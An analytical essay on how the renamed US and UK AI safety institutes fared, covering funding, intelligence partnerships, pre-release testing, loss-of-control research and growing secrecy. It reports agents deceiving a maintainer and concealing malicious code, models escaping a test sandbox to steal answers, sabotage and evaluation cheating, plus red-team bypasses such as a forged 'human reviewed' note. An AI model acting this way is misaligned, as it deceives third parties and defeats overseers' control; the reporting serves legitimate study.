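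This explanation has two problems. OpenAI's appeal came more than a year after the centre's narrow escape, so it is weak evidence of who defended the office in February and March 2025. And if companies had only wanted a contact in Washington, Lutnick could have given them one and dropped the chemical-weapons evaluations.

The security frame explains why he kept them. It doesn't explain the dismissals well, unless someone made the security case before the new name existed. It also doesn't explain why funding stayed flat for three years, since a government that truly saw the centre as a defence against weapons of mass destruction could have found more than $10 million. Lutnick adopted both the security frame and the companies' interest on the same day in June 2025, so their effects can't be separated by timing.

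Most likely, the contact role gave a pro-business administration a reason to have the office at all, and the security frame determined which tests it would run. Congress funded the office throughout, starting when it was still called a safety institute. If so, the frame preserved some of the work but was not the main reason the institution survived. A record of who argued for the institute in early 2025, and how, could overturn that judgement.

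### Survival without influence

Transformer wrote in July 2026 that CAISI "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined", citing mainly the government's decision in June to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fall received a briefing on what the technology could do, and his office appears to have tested the model days before it went offline. But the outcome depended on a contest among people with access to the president. Transformer names the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick.

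The department that houses the centre made that decision about a dangerous frontier model on security grounds. If expert testing was going to influence any decision, it should have influenced that one. The centre has since stopped publishing its assessments, and its officials have started reporting informally to the White House.

In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The choice of an intelligence chief suggests how the strategy could backfire, since a president who accepts that AI is a security matter may turn to senior security officials and pass over a small technical office at NIST. The contest in June doesn't fit that pattern especially well, though, because most of the people involved were political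 and economic advisers who were all close to Trump.

Transformer also compares the reports that companies publish alongside new models. The reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is suggestive, but companies choose what to include, and CAISI may have given them findings that they left out.

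Supporters of the strategy can reply that a weak office is easier to rebuild than a closed one. CAISI kept a staff that had taken years to assemble, including Paul Christiano, formerly head of language model alignment at OpenAI. It also kept its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could extend when the White House became interested. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that nothing might happen for a while, until "some scary thing happens" and many people suddenly want to strengthen the centre.

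Congress has started to act a little like this. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill from Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that sum, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources instead pointed to a House rule that kept the bill under a $20 million ceiling set by appropriators. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. In July, when Obernolte urged the committee to give the centre more, he cited a new disclosure that OpenAI had lost control of a model, which then attacked another company, Hugging Face. The centre had survived with a mandate for weapons and cyberattacks, and he was using loss of control to argue for it, much as the strategy's supporters would have hoped.

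But rebuilding has been slow so far. When Mythos arrived, the British institute published its findings within six days, while the American agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks later. A government can also move quickly without a surviving office. In 2023, Britain went from a new taskforce to a permanent institute in about five months because ministers gave it money and authority from the start.

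The case for rebuilding also depends on experts staying until the money comes. Kratsios told the House committee that government struggles to recruit people who could earn far more in private companies. By November the Associated Press was reporting that staff were leaving the centre, so Congress would have to pay for their replacements as well as for additional staff.

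## What access did it bring to intelligence agencies and unreleased models?

Both institutes work with intelligence agencies and test models before release, and their findings have led OpenAI and Anthropic to fix serious flaws. But most of these arrangements began in 2024, when both institutes still had "safety" in their names. The security framing probably widened their access later. It also led to the National Security Agency (NSA), which uses the models itself, doing part of the American testing. In September 2026, the White House cited security as its reason for delaying British access to American models.

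### Why testers need secrets and consent

A civilian tester needs help from people with classified knowledge to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon is accurate and goes beyond what is already public. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, it is also hard for a private company to evaluate nuclear risks alone because the information is sensitive.

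Testing an unreleased model also requires its developer's consent, and developers can grant more or less access. If the tester gets only the finished product and it refuses to answer, the tester learns that the refusal works but not what information the model contains. Developers therefore sometimes provide a "helpful-only" version, which lacks some of the usual safeguards. They can also share internal documents or show testers how their monitoring systems score each attempt.

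### How a weapons evaluation works

In outline, an evaluation of this kind goes through six steps.

1. Specialists describe the threat: who might misuse the model, and where they would most need help. This takes cleared experts, meaning people whom the government has vetted to see secret information.
2. The testers write questions. Cleared experts have to take part if the questions themselves would reveal what is difficult about building the weapon.
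3. AI specialists put the questions to the model and try to get past its safeguards. They need clearance only if the questions are secret, in which case the model also has to run in a secure facility.
4. Cleared experts judge whether the answers are accurate and whether they add anything to public knowledge.
5. The testers report to the developer. Someone with clearance has to turn the finding into a form that the company's staff may read.
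6. The developer changes its safeguards, and the testers try again.

The best-documented example is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The NNSA began testing the model Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed no frontier model had previously run in a top secret environment.

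After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that the company's staff could use. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that, as a last check, the agency confirmed whether the classifier had correctly judged more than 300 invented test prompts. The classifier reached 96% accuracy in preliminary tests, and Anthropic now runs it on real conversations, though it can still flag innocent ones.

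In this case, an agency's secret knowledge led to a safeguard that the company could hardly have built by itself. But that agency was neither of the renamed institutes, and its work began 14 months before CAISI got its name.

### TRAINS and the British partnerships

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce is the main link between civilian testers and security agencies in the United States. The US AI Safety Institute founded it on 20 November 2024 and became its chair. NIST lists its first members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests together and run joint exercises on subjects ranging from biological weapons to conventional military capabilities.

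By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies. The growth may be smaller than it sounds, because the founding list already had seven or eight, counting bodies such as the NSA separately from their parent departments.

TRAINS implemented a national security memorandum that President Biden had issued a month earlier, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI* reported that the memorandum created ways for the institute to work with the intelligence community and the defence and energy departments. The memorandum also required the Energy Department to maintain both classified and unclassified testing of AI models for nuclear risks, according to the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial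 Intelligence*.

According to a summary by the Center for Health Security (2024), the institute and two departments had 210 days to plan classified evaluations of whether models could help someone create a biological threat. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. Any security-led programme faces this difficulty, because a foreign government that learns of secret biological tests has little reason to assume they are defensive.

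Britain's links are harder to assess. The February 2025 announcement brought the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. Startups Magazine reported that the institute would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. According to The Star, some of the institute's staff come from the intelligence agencies, and it works with national security agencies to identify and prepare for new threats. Its interim director came from GCHQ.

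None of this shows what the British testers learned from their partners. The AI Security Institute says its work is too sensitive to publish all its methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the defence laboratory supplied decisive knowledge or mostly lent its reputation.

British intelligence agencies were already willing to work with outside AI researchers before the renaming. In November 2024 the government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a separate partnership between intelligence agencies, universities, government departments and a company, Plexal. Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security for UK national security* describes the laboratory's mission as reducing risks "to and from AI". Supporters of the security frame can point out that the laboratory had "security" in its name from the start.

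### The testing agreements of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Two months later, the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before its release, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes.

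On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under terms the centre had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directions and Trump's AI Action Plan.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified environments. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through TRAINS, so the agreements also provide for access to people with classified knowledge.

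The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations before the announcement, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The new agreements therefore extended an existing practice to more companies.

Within a week the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), a Reuters report, found no clear reason for the removal. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, relays the Washington Post's explanation that the White House was sensitive about the subject. Commerce officials and national security aides were fighting over who should test AI models.

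### What the companies fixed

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes.

CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. They then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

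UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until GPT-5's release in August. OpenAI gave the testers helpful-only models, unreleased versions of its safeguards, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week. The testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI changed its software, its policy enforcement and the training of some classifiers. By the end, UK AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger. A universal jailbreak, an attack that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, now required sophisticated methods, and developing one set off many warnings.

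Both institutes attacked the classifiers that protected Anthropic models such as Claude Opus 4. A false note claiming that a human had already reviewed the conversation could get harmful material past an early version. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits much of this to the testers' deep access, which included live scores showing how close each attempt had come.

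These accounts come from the companies themselves, which had reasons to present the partnerships as a success. The institutes confirmed them only in general terms. CAISI referred readers to the two posts in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), and Britain's AI Security Institute confirmed in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that the testers had received non-public tools and details of safeguards. Still, both companies admitted specific, embarrassing weaknesses, which makes their accounts more credible than ordinary publicity.

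The fixes are better evidence of access to models than of access to classified information. Skilled private researchers might have found most of these flaws if the companies had given them the same access. Anthropic credits governments with expertise in intelligence analysis and in working out how attackers might operate, and biological specialists took part in the British work. But the nuclear classifier is the only published result that clearly depended on classified knowledge.

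### How much of the access did the frame cause?

| Date | New access | Relation to the renaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | NNSA starts testing Claude | Before |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements | Before |
| November 2024 | TRAINS taskforce | Before |
| February 2025 | Partnership with the British defence laboratory | Same day |
| May to August 2025 | In-depth testing of OpenAI's biological safeguards | After the British change |
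| May 2026 | Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | After |

The early dates are evidence against the idea that the new names brought this access, but security arguments still could have. Biden's memorandum presented some AI risks as national security matters and used that reasoning to connect a "safety" institute with the intelligence agencies. The institute could therefore make a security case for particular tests without giving up its name or its wider purpose. A supporter of the renaming would have to argue that the Trump administration would have cut these connections if the name had stayed, which is possible but untested.

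Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, has dealt with both administrations. In a 2026 Freeman Spogli Institute podcast, *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, she said that many of her conversations with government had stayed the same, although the subject had become more prominent and public. Her job may make the continuity look greater than it was, since people in such roles mostly meet officials who already care about national security.

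The May 2026 agreements fit the national-security framing better, because CAISI presented them as national security testing and included classified work in them. But Anthropic had announced Mythos a month earlier, and that probably did more than the framing to bring about the agreements.

The White House restricted Britain's access even though Britain had the clearer security label. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It dropped the request about two weeks later, according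 to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The interruption was short, but it shows a weakness in the argument for national-security framing. Once a government regards an unreleased model as a security asset, it has a reason to keep the model from other countries' testers, even those of a close ally. The British institute depends heavily on American companies, so it has more to lose from this than CAISI does.

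### Agencies that both use and judge the models

By the spring of 2026, the NSA was trying out Mythos and seeking a role in testing such models. Mitchell noted an April Axios report that the agency was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. In May, Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported that the agency had been testing it. The article also quoted Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who wanted the NSA to have "the most capable hacking tools". He was defending the agency's early access as a user, during a debate about who should evaluate the models.

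The White House's cyber director had proposed a testing centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials objected that this would drive companies away from voluntary cooperation, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Access to unreleased models depends on companies' consent, and a company may hesitate to show the weak points in its safeguards to an agency whose work includes breaking into computers.

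The national security side won much of what it wanted in June. Executive Order 14409 set up classified benchmarking of models' hacking abilities and gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models are "covered" and so qualify for the voluntary review. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department has only a consultative role in developing the tests. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that developers can't refuse the "covered" label, even if they decline to share the model.

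A related directive that month required defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) explains that "access" could mean buying a service, running a copy on government computers, or testing. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model. The article also cites New York Times reporting that the agency was testing Mythos on the defences of American military networks and as a way to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

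An agency in this position may play down a model's dangers if it wants to use the model soon, or exaggerate them if it wants to keep a powerful hacking tool out of other hands. If its own hackers find a way around the safeguards useful, it may also be tempted not to tell the developer. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent was valuable because OpenAI heard about the flaws immediately, and an agency that wants to exploit such flaws has less reason to report them.

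There is no public case of the NSA's use of a model distorting its judgement of that model. Its experience as a user also helps it judge, since few organisations know as much about breaking into well-defended networks. Using a model hasn't given the NSA control over what happens to it. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

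Uren argued in May that the intelligence agencies should be involved wherever they have special knowledge but should not control the whole process. He noted that biological and chemical weapons are not really the NSA's field. TRAINS already worked roughly this way, with a civilian office as chair and the NSA as one of several members. The June order left the taskforce in place but told the NSA to decide which models most need attention based on hacking ability alone. A model poor at hacking but unusually good at biology could therefore fall outside the review.

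## Does work on loss of control survive under a security mandate?

Britain's renamed institute has expanded its work on loss of control. In the United States, CAISI has published very little on the subject, which isn't named in its official duties. Supporters hoped that a security label would protect this work under a government hostile to "safety". Only the American government fits that description, so its record is the better test of the strategy.

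### What the two mandates cover

The American column below comes from the duties NIST lists for the centre, which have barely changed since June 2025. The British column comes from Kyle's letter to the science committee on 24 February 2025.

| Subject | American duties | Kyle's letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | Biosecurity and chemical weapons | Chemical and biological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Cybersecurity | Cyberattacks |
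| Crime | No mention | Fraud and child sexual abuse |
| Covert behaviour by models | A possible danger in adversaries' systems | No mention |
| Risks from the models themselves | No mention | A possibility that Britain "cannot afford to ignore" |
| Bias | No mention | A matter for other programmes |
| Standard for choosing risks | "Demonstrable risks" | The "most serious risks", including future ones |

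On paper, CAISI could take up loss of control without new instructions, because the words "such as" leave its list of risks open. But the word "demonstrable" is an obstacle, because in June 2025 the evidence that AI systems might escape human control came mainly from experiments and theory, whereas cyberattacks had already happened and nerve agents already existed.

Kyle never used the words "loss of control", but he described the idea in his passage on the models themselves. He admitted that the government did not yet know the full extent of such risks, but still wanted them on the agenda. An American official could read the same uncertainty as a reason to leave them out.

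### British research since the renaming

Less than a month after the renaming, the British institute was recruiting for two teams "to counter loss of control", according to UK AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. One works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and the other on control (safeguards that hold even when a system tries to get around them).

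UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* followed in May 2025. It covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The autonomous systems team studies whether models could evade the measures meant to restrain them, and whether they are inclined to try. It had built 50 tasks that measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to copy a model's parameters out of a computer system without another AI system noticing, while also doing a legitimate job.

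The team also planned tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly to hide what it can do. A model could do this without a human attacker, for instance by behaving well until it sees evidence that the date for pre-deployment tests has passed.

Most of these interests predate the security name. UK AISI's list of publications shows that in August 2024 the institute announced research on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting), with a focus on loss of control and autonomy. So the new mandate allowed researchers to continue work they had already started, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still describes the institute as dedicated to "AI safety and security research".

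The institute also funds outside researchers to work on the problem through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for the first 60 grants. One went to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, for an AI system designed to have few goals of its own. Another went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives might keep AI systems in check.

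These projects are unusual for a security body. The fund made them fit through broad wording. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* includes the question of how to stop AI systems from taking actions "that pose risks to our collective security", a phrase that could cover almost any serious accident.

The funding may not be regular, however. The February announcement promised another round of applications that summer, but a later notice on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute gave no reason for the change, which could be a delay, a redesign or a loss of priority. It still expects to offer other academic grants.

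### A sabotage study and an accidental discovery

AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, including research on making later models safe. A model that secretly sabotaged this research could make its successors more dangerous. In April 2026 UK AISI published a study of that risk, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which tested four of Anthropic's Claude models, two of them before release.

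The researchers wrote 297 scenarios in which a model works alone as a research agent inside an AI company. In some of them, the research threatens the model's own continued operation. AI graders and human reviewers then looked for sabotage in the records. They found no case in which a model started to sabotage the work unprompted.

In a second test, the researchers had another model write the beginning of a sabotage attempt, then gave it to the tested model as if it were that model's own earlier work. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued after reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as harmless 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

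The absence of unprompted sabotage is only partly reassuring. All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better because they recognised a test. The 7% figure, by contrast, may overstate the risk, since a model may rarely inherit half-finished sabotage in practice.

Stronger evidence came by accident three months later, when the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which AI agents practise hacking. It ran seven models through 122 attempts. In 10 of these, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took actions against real people and organisations on the open internet. The investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

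In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another agent left messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

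The institute's own choices contributed to the agents' misbehavior. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so that it could measure the models' full ability. Faulty prompts in some runs also led agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with adequate instructions, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The institute found no real-world harm as a result.

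This is good evidence that tools built for security work can also help with work on loss of control. A test of hacking ability exposed deception and unauthorised action in a way that the 297 purpose-built scenarios had not. It also helped that the institute had staff who wanted to explain this behaviour. They published an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour in October, and in September they reported that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, attacked software supply chains without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

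### What CAISI has published

The American centre, CAISI, has found similar behaviour but studied it more narrowly, as cheating on evaluations. In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported for CAISI on a search of its past evaluation records. Some models had looked up answers online. Others had crashed a server instead of exploiting the flaw the task was about, or disabled the checks that would have marked their code as wrong.

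Successful cheating appeared in 0.1% to 0.3% of the records on two public benchmarks, depending on the method, and reached 4.8% on an internal hacking test. All figures are lower bounds.

Hamin and Edelman treated cheating as a measurement problem, because a model that finds the answer online may look better at hacking than it is. In the background to their article, NIST set aside models' willingness to break the spirit of their instructions as "a separate and important issue", though it is the main issue for anyone worried about loss of control. The British institute published its own study of cheating in July 2026, after finding the behaviour in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

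CAISI came closer to the subject in January 2026, when it asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. NIST listed among the dangers models that "pursue misaligned objectives" and so harm security even when no adversary has interfered with them. MeriTalk quotes the centre's concern about the behaviour of "uncompromised models". Although loss of control does not appear in the mandate, part of the problem now falls within it, probably under the duty to write guidelines for securing AI systems.

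Researchers at Princeton University replied in *RFC AI Agent Security* that even this was too narrow. They argued that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat", because the same agent often produces different results when it repeats a task under identical conditions. An unreliable agent with access to important systems can do damage without pursuing any goal of its own.

CAISI's public work on loss of control, a request for advice and a study of cheating, is small next to Britain's. The mandate is one possible reason, but CAISI also has far less money and fewer staff. It may do more in private, since it employs Christiano, a specialist in alignment. The public record supports only the claim that the security label did not forbid work on loss of control in the United States, but did not produce a visible research programme either.

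### Why loss of control fits badly

Officials who think in terms of national security usually look for an adversary, a record of attacks and a foreign source. Loss of control had none of these when the institutes changed their names. The most capable models come from American companies, and the administration had made CAISI the industry's main contact in government. Treating those companies' products as a threat in themselves would have gone against the spirit of the policy that kept the centre open.

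The first loss-of-control incident occurred in July 2026. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, describes how two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from an isolated test environment. They found previously unknown software flaws, moved through the company's network to a computer with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI apparently learned of the break-in only about a week later.

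Anthropic has reported four incidents of its own, in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The OpenAI case is the most troubling because the models got past a barrier meant to contain them.

These incidents make loss of control "demonstrable" in a limited sense, because the models were trying to complete tasks people had given them, and people stopped them. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from another Washington think tank, cautions that research has not shown that deployed frontier models have lasting goals incompatible with human control. However, insisting on a demonstration of the catastrophic version would mean waiting until it was too late, because that version is irreversible by definition.

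Loss of control is still hard to fit into a national-security framing because the risk comes from American companies' own models. CNAS points out that the US government has no oversight of models that companies use only internally, and wants the White House to extend Executive Order 14409 to cover the powerful ones. It also wants more research on alignment. That a security think tank now makes these requests suggests the framing can expand to include loss of control. But this expansion came after an attack on an American company, and the strategy's supporters had hoped to prepare for such events in advance.

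### The model as an insider threat

Security agencies have a category for dangers from their own side. An insider threat is a person with legitimate access who leaks secrets or sabotages the work. Some advocates of loss-of-control research have argued, in effect, that an advanced AI model belongs in this category.

Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) makes the case for work on loss of control without using the term. Apollo tests models for scheming, which means pursuing misaligned goals while hiding them. Its argument starts from two principles already in the American government's rules for AI: a system should be reliable, and its operators should be able to control it and switch it off. A scheming model would meet neither. Inside a defence or intelligence agency, it might lie to analysts, leak confidential data or blackmail officials to avoid being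 shut down.

Apollo therefore recommends that agencies test models for such behaviour before trusting them with important work, starting with unclassified information and low stakes. A model may pass the tests and still be scheming, so agencies should also check whether their other safeguards would contain it.

Comparing an AI model to an insider threat helps fit loss of control into a security mandate. The comparison treats the model as the adversary. It doesn't depend on a past disaster, because agencies vet new staff before anyone has betrayed them. It also applies to models built domestically, since most insiders are citizens.

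Other papers describe loss of control in similar security terms. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), also from Apollo, presents it as a threat to both national security and society. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies "indications and warning", the intelligence practice of watching for early signs of an attack.

The insider argument, however, protects the government as a customer and gives an agency little reason to care about a model that misbehaves in a hospital or in a company's own laboratory, the setting of the British sabotage study. It also directs attention to disloyalty, and an agency that screened only for hidden goals could approve a model like the agent that invented identities to push its code. As far as anyone can tell, that agent was trying too hard to finish the job it had been given.

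### Harms outside the mandate

Even if the British institute's work on loss of control succeeded completely, it would not cover much of what the institute had promised to study. The Ada Lovelace Institute called the change a "significant narrowing of focus". In Say's report, the Ada Lovelace Institute listed AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment among subjects that still needed attention, and complained that it was unclear whether the government had any plan for them. It also told The Independent, in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, and pointed to past scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain.

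Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, raised a different objection from the complaint that the institute was abandoning wider public harms. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would lead to military AI systems being approved before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. The British institute has not met that demand. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all support its Alignment Project, and the institute needs companies' consent to test their unreleased models. The project's money goes to outside researchers, which limits the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

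The early record partly supports Hogarth's claim that security was the focus from the start, which Kyle (2025) echoed in Parliament. The institute's first published round of tests, in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry, biology, the abilities of AI agents and the strength of safeguards, and did not cover bias. But The Independent noted that the institute's remit before the change also included AI's wider effects on society.

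Some of that wider work resumed under other names. The May 2025 research agenda added work on societal resilience, with plans to study overreliance on AI, health risks and disruption of the labour market. The institute has since published research on whether chatbots misinform voters and on how much AI raises workers' productivity. It therefore studies jobs, one of the subjects the Ada Lovelace Institute feared it would neglect.

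The agenda's list of societal risks still leaves out discrimination, which Kyle had assigned to the Fairness Innovation Challenge and to his department's work on AI assurance. The challenge supports people who develop remedies for bias, which is useful but different from testing frontier models for bias before millions of people use them.

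## How much has become secret?

American testing of frontier models has become much more secretive since June 2026. CAISI was reportedly ordered to stop publishing its assessments. The White House then wrote rules for reviewing new models, showed them only to selected companies, and in October refused to release them under freedom of information law. Britain's institute, which is more explicitly labelled a security body, has kept publishing, even about its own mistakes. The security framing made American secrecy easier to justify, but the British record suggests it didn't make secrecy inevitable.

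### What Executive Order 14409 made secret

Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June 2026. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up two things.

- **Benchmarking.** The agencies had to create a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good models are at hacking, and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
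- **A voluntary framework.** Developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who would get the model early.

The order uses the word "classified" only for the benchmarking. The framework also has confidentiality terms, but they require the government to protect the developers' models and intellectual property.

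The agencies may share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It isn't clear who decides what is appropriate. The order's next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, took this to mean that the director decides when to share results. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), took it to mean the decision about which models are covered, and pointed out that the order gave that decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

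The law firm's reading fits the wording better, since "determination" most naturally refers back to the instruction to "determine the threshold". If Budd is right, the head of an intelligence agency controls who sees the results. Otherwise, the agencies that run the benchmarking decide, and the NSA is one of them. Either way, the order makes no provision for telling the public anything.

### The halt to publication

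On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Budd cited that article on 26 June, when he wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and to Kratsios about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

The exact scope of those instructions isn't public, but they evidently did not cover everything. The centre later published reports on Chinese models, and NIST released its draft guide to measuring uplift in November. The halt seems to have mainly affected findings about American models.

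Budd praised the NSA's expertise, wanted it to work with CAISI, and accepted that foreign governments might steal American models or tamper with them. But he argued that publishing findings also serves the country, because researchers can build on them and businesses can avoid unsafe products, as they could after CAISI described security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Published comparisons also let Americans see how Chinese models measure up against their own.

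In his letter, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House only to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", which leaves officials free to decide how much is possible. The headline of his office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), was firmer. His best examples concerned Chinese products, so the White House could meet much of his argument without publishing anything about American ones.

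### The withheld framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). An unnamed official acknowledged that the document was unclassified but said this didn't mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone (Protect Democracy, *Complaint*, 2026).

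On 4 August, White House staff briefed invited companies on the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia employees took part and that the order does not require the government to publish the framework.

Some of the framework's contents leaked to the press through anonymous sources, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects the reports. According to these, the framework covers only closed-source models with advanced capabilities that could endanger national security, but does not clearly define "advanced" capabilities or the danger. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment that logs every use, and even the developer's employees would have restricted access.

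Protect Democracy is an American non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government. On 7 August it used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, to ask four agencies for the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis. It asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, the software-flaw clearing house that the June order had called for. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or the threshold. When the agencies had produced nothing by 1 September, it sued.

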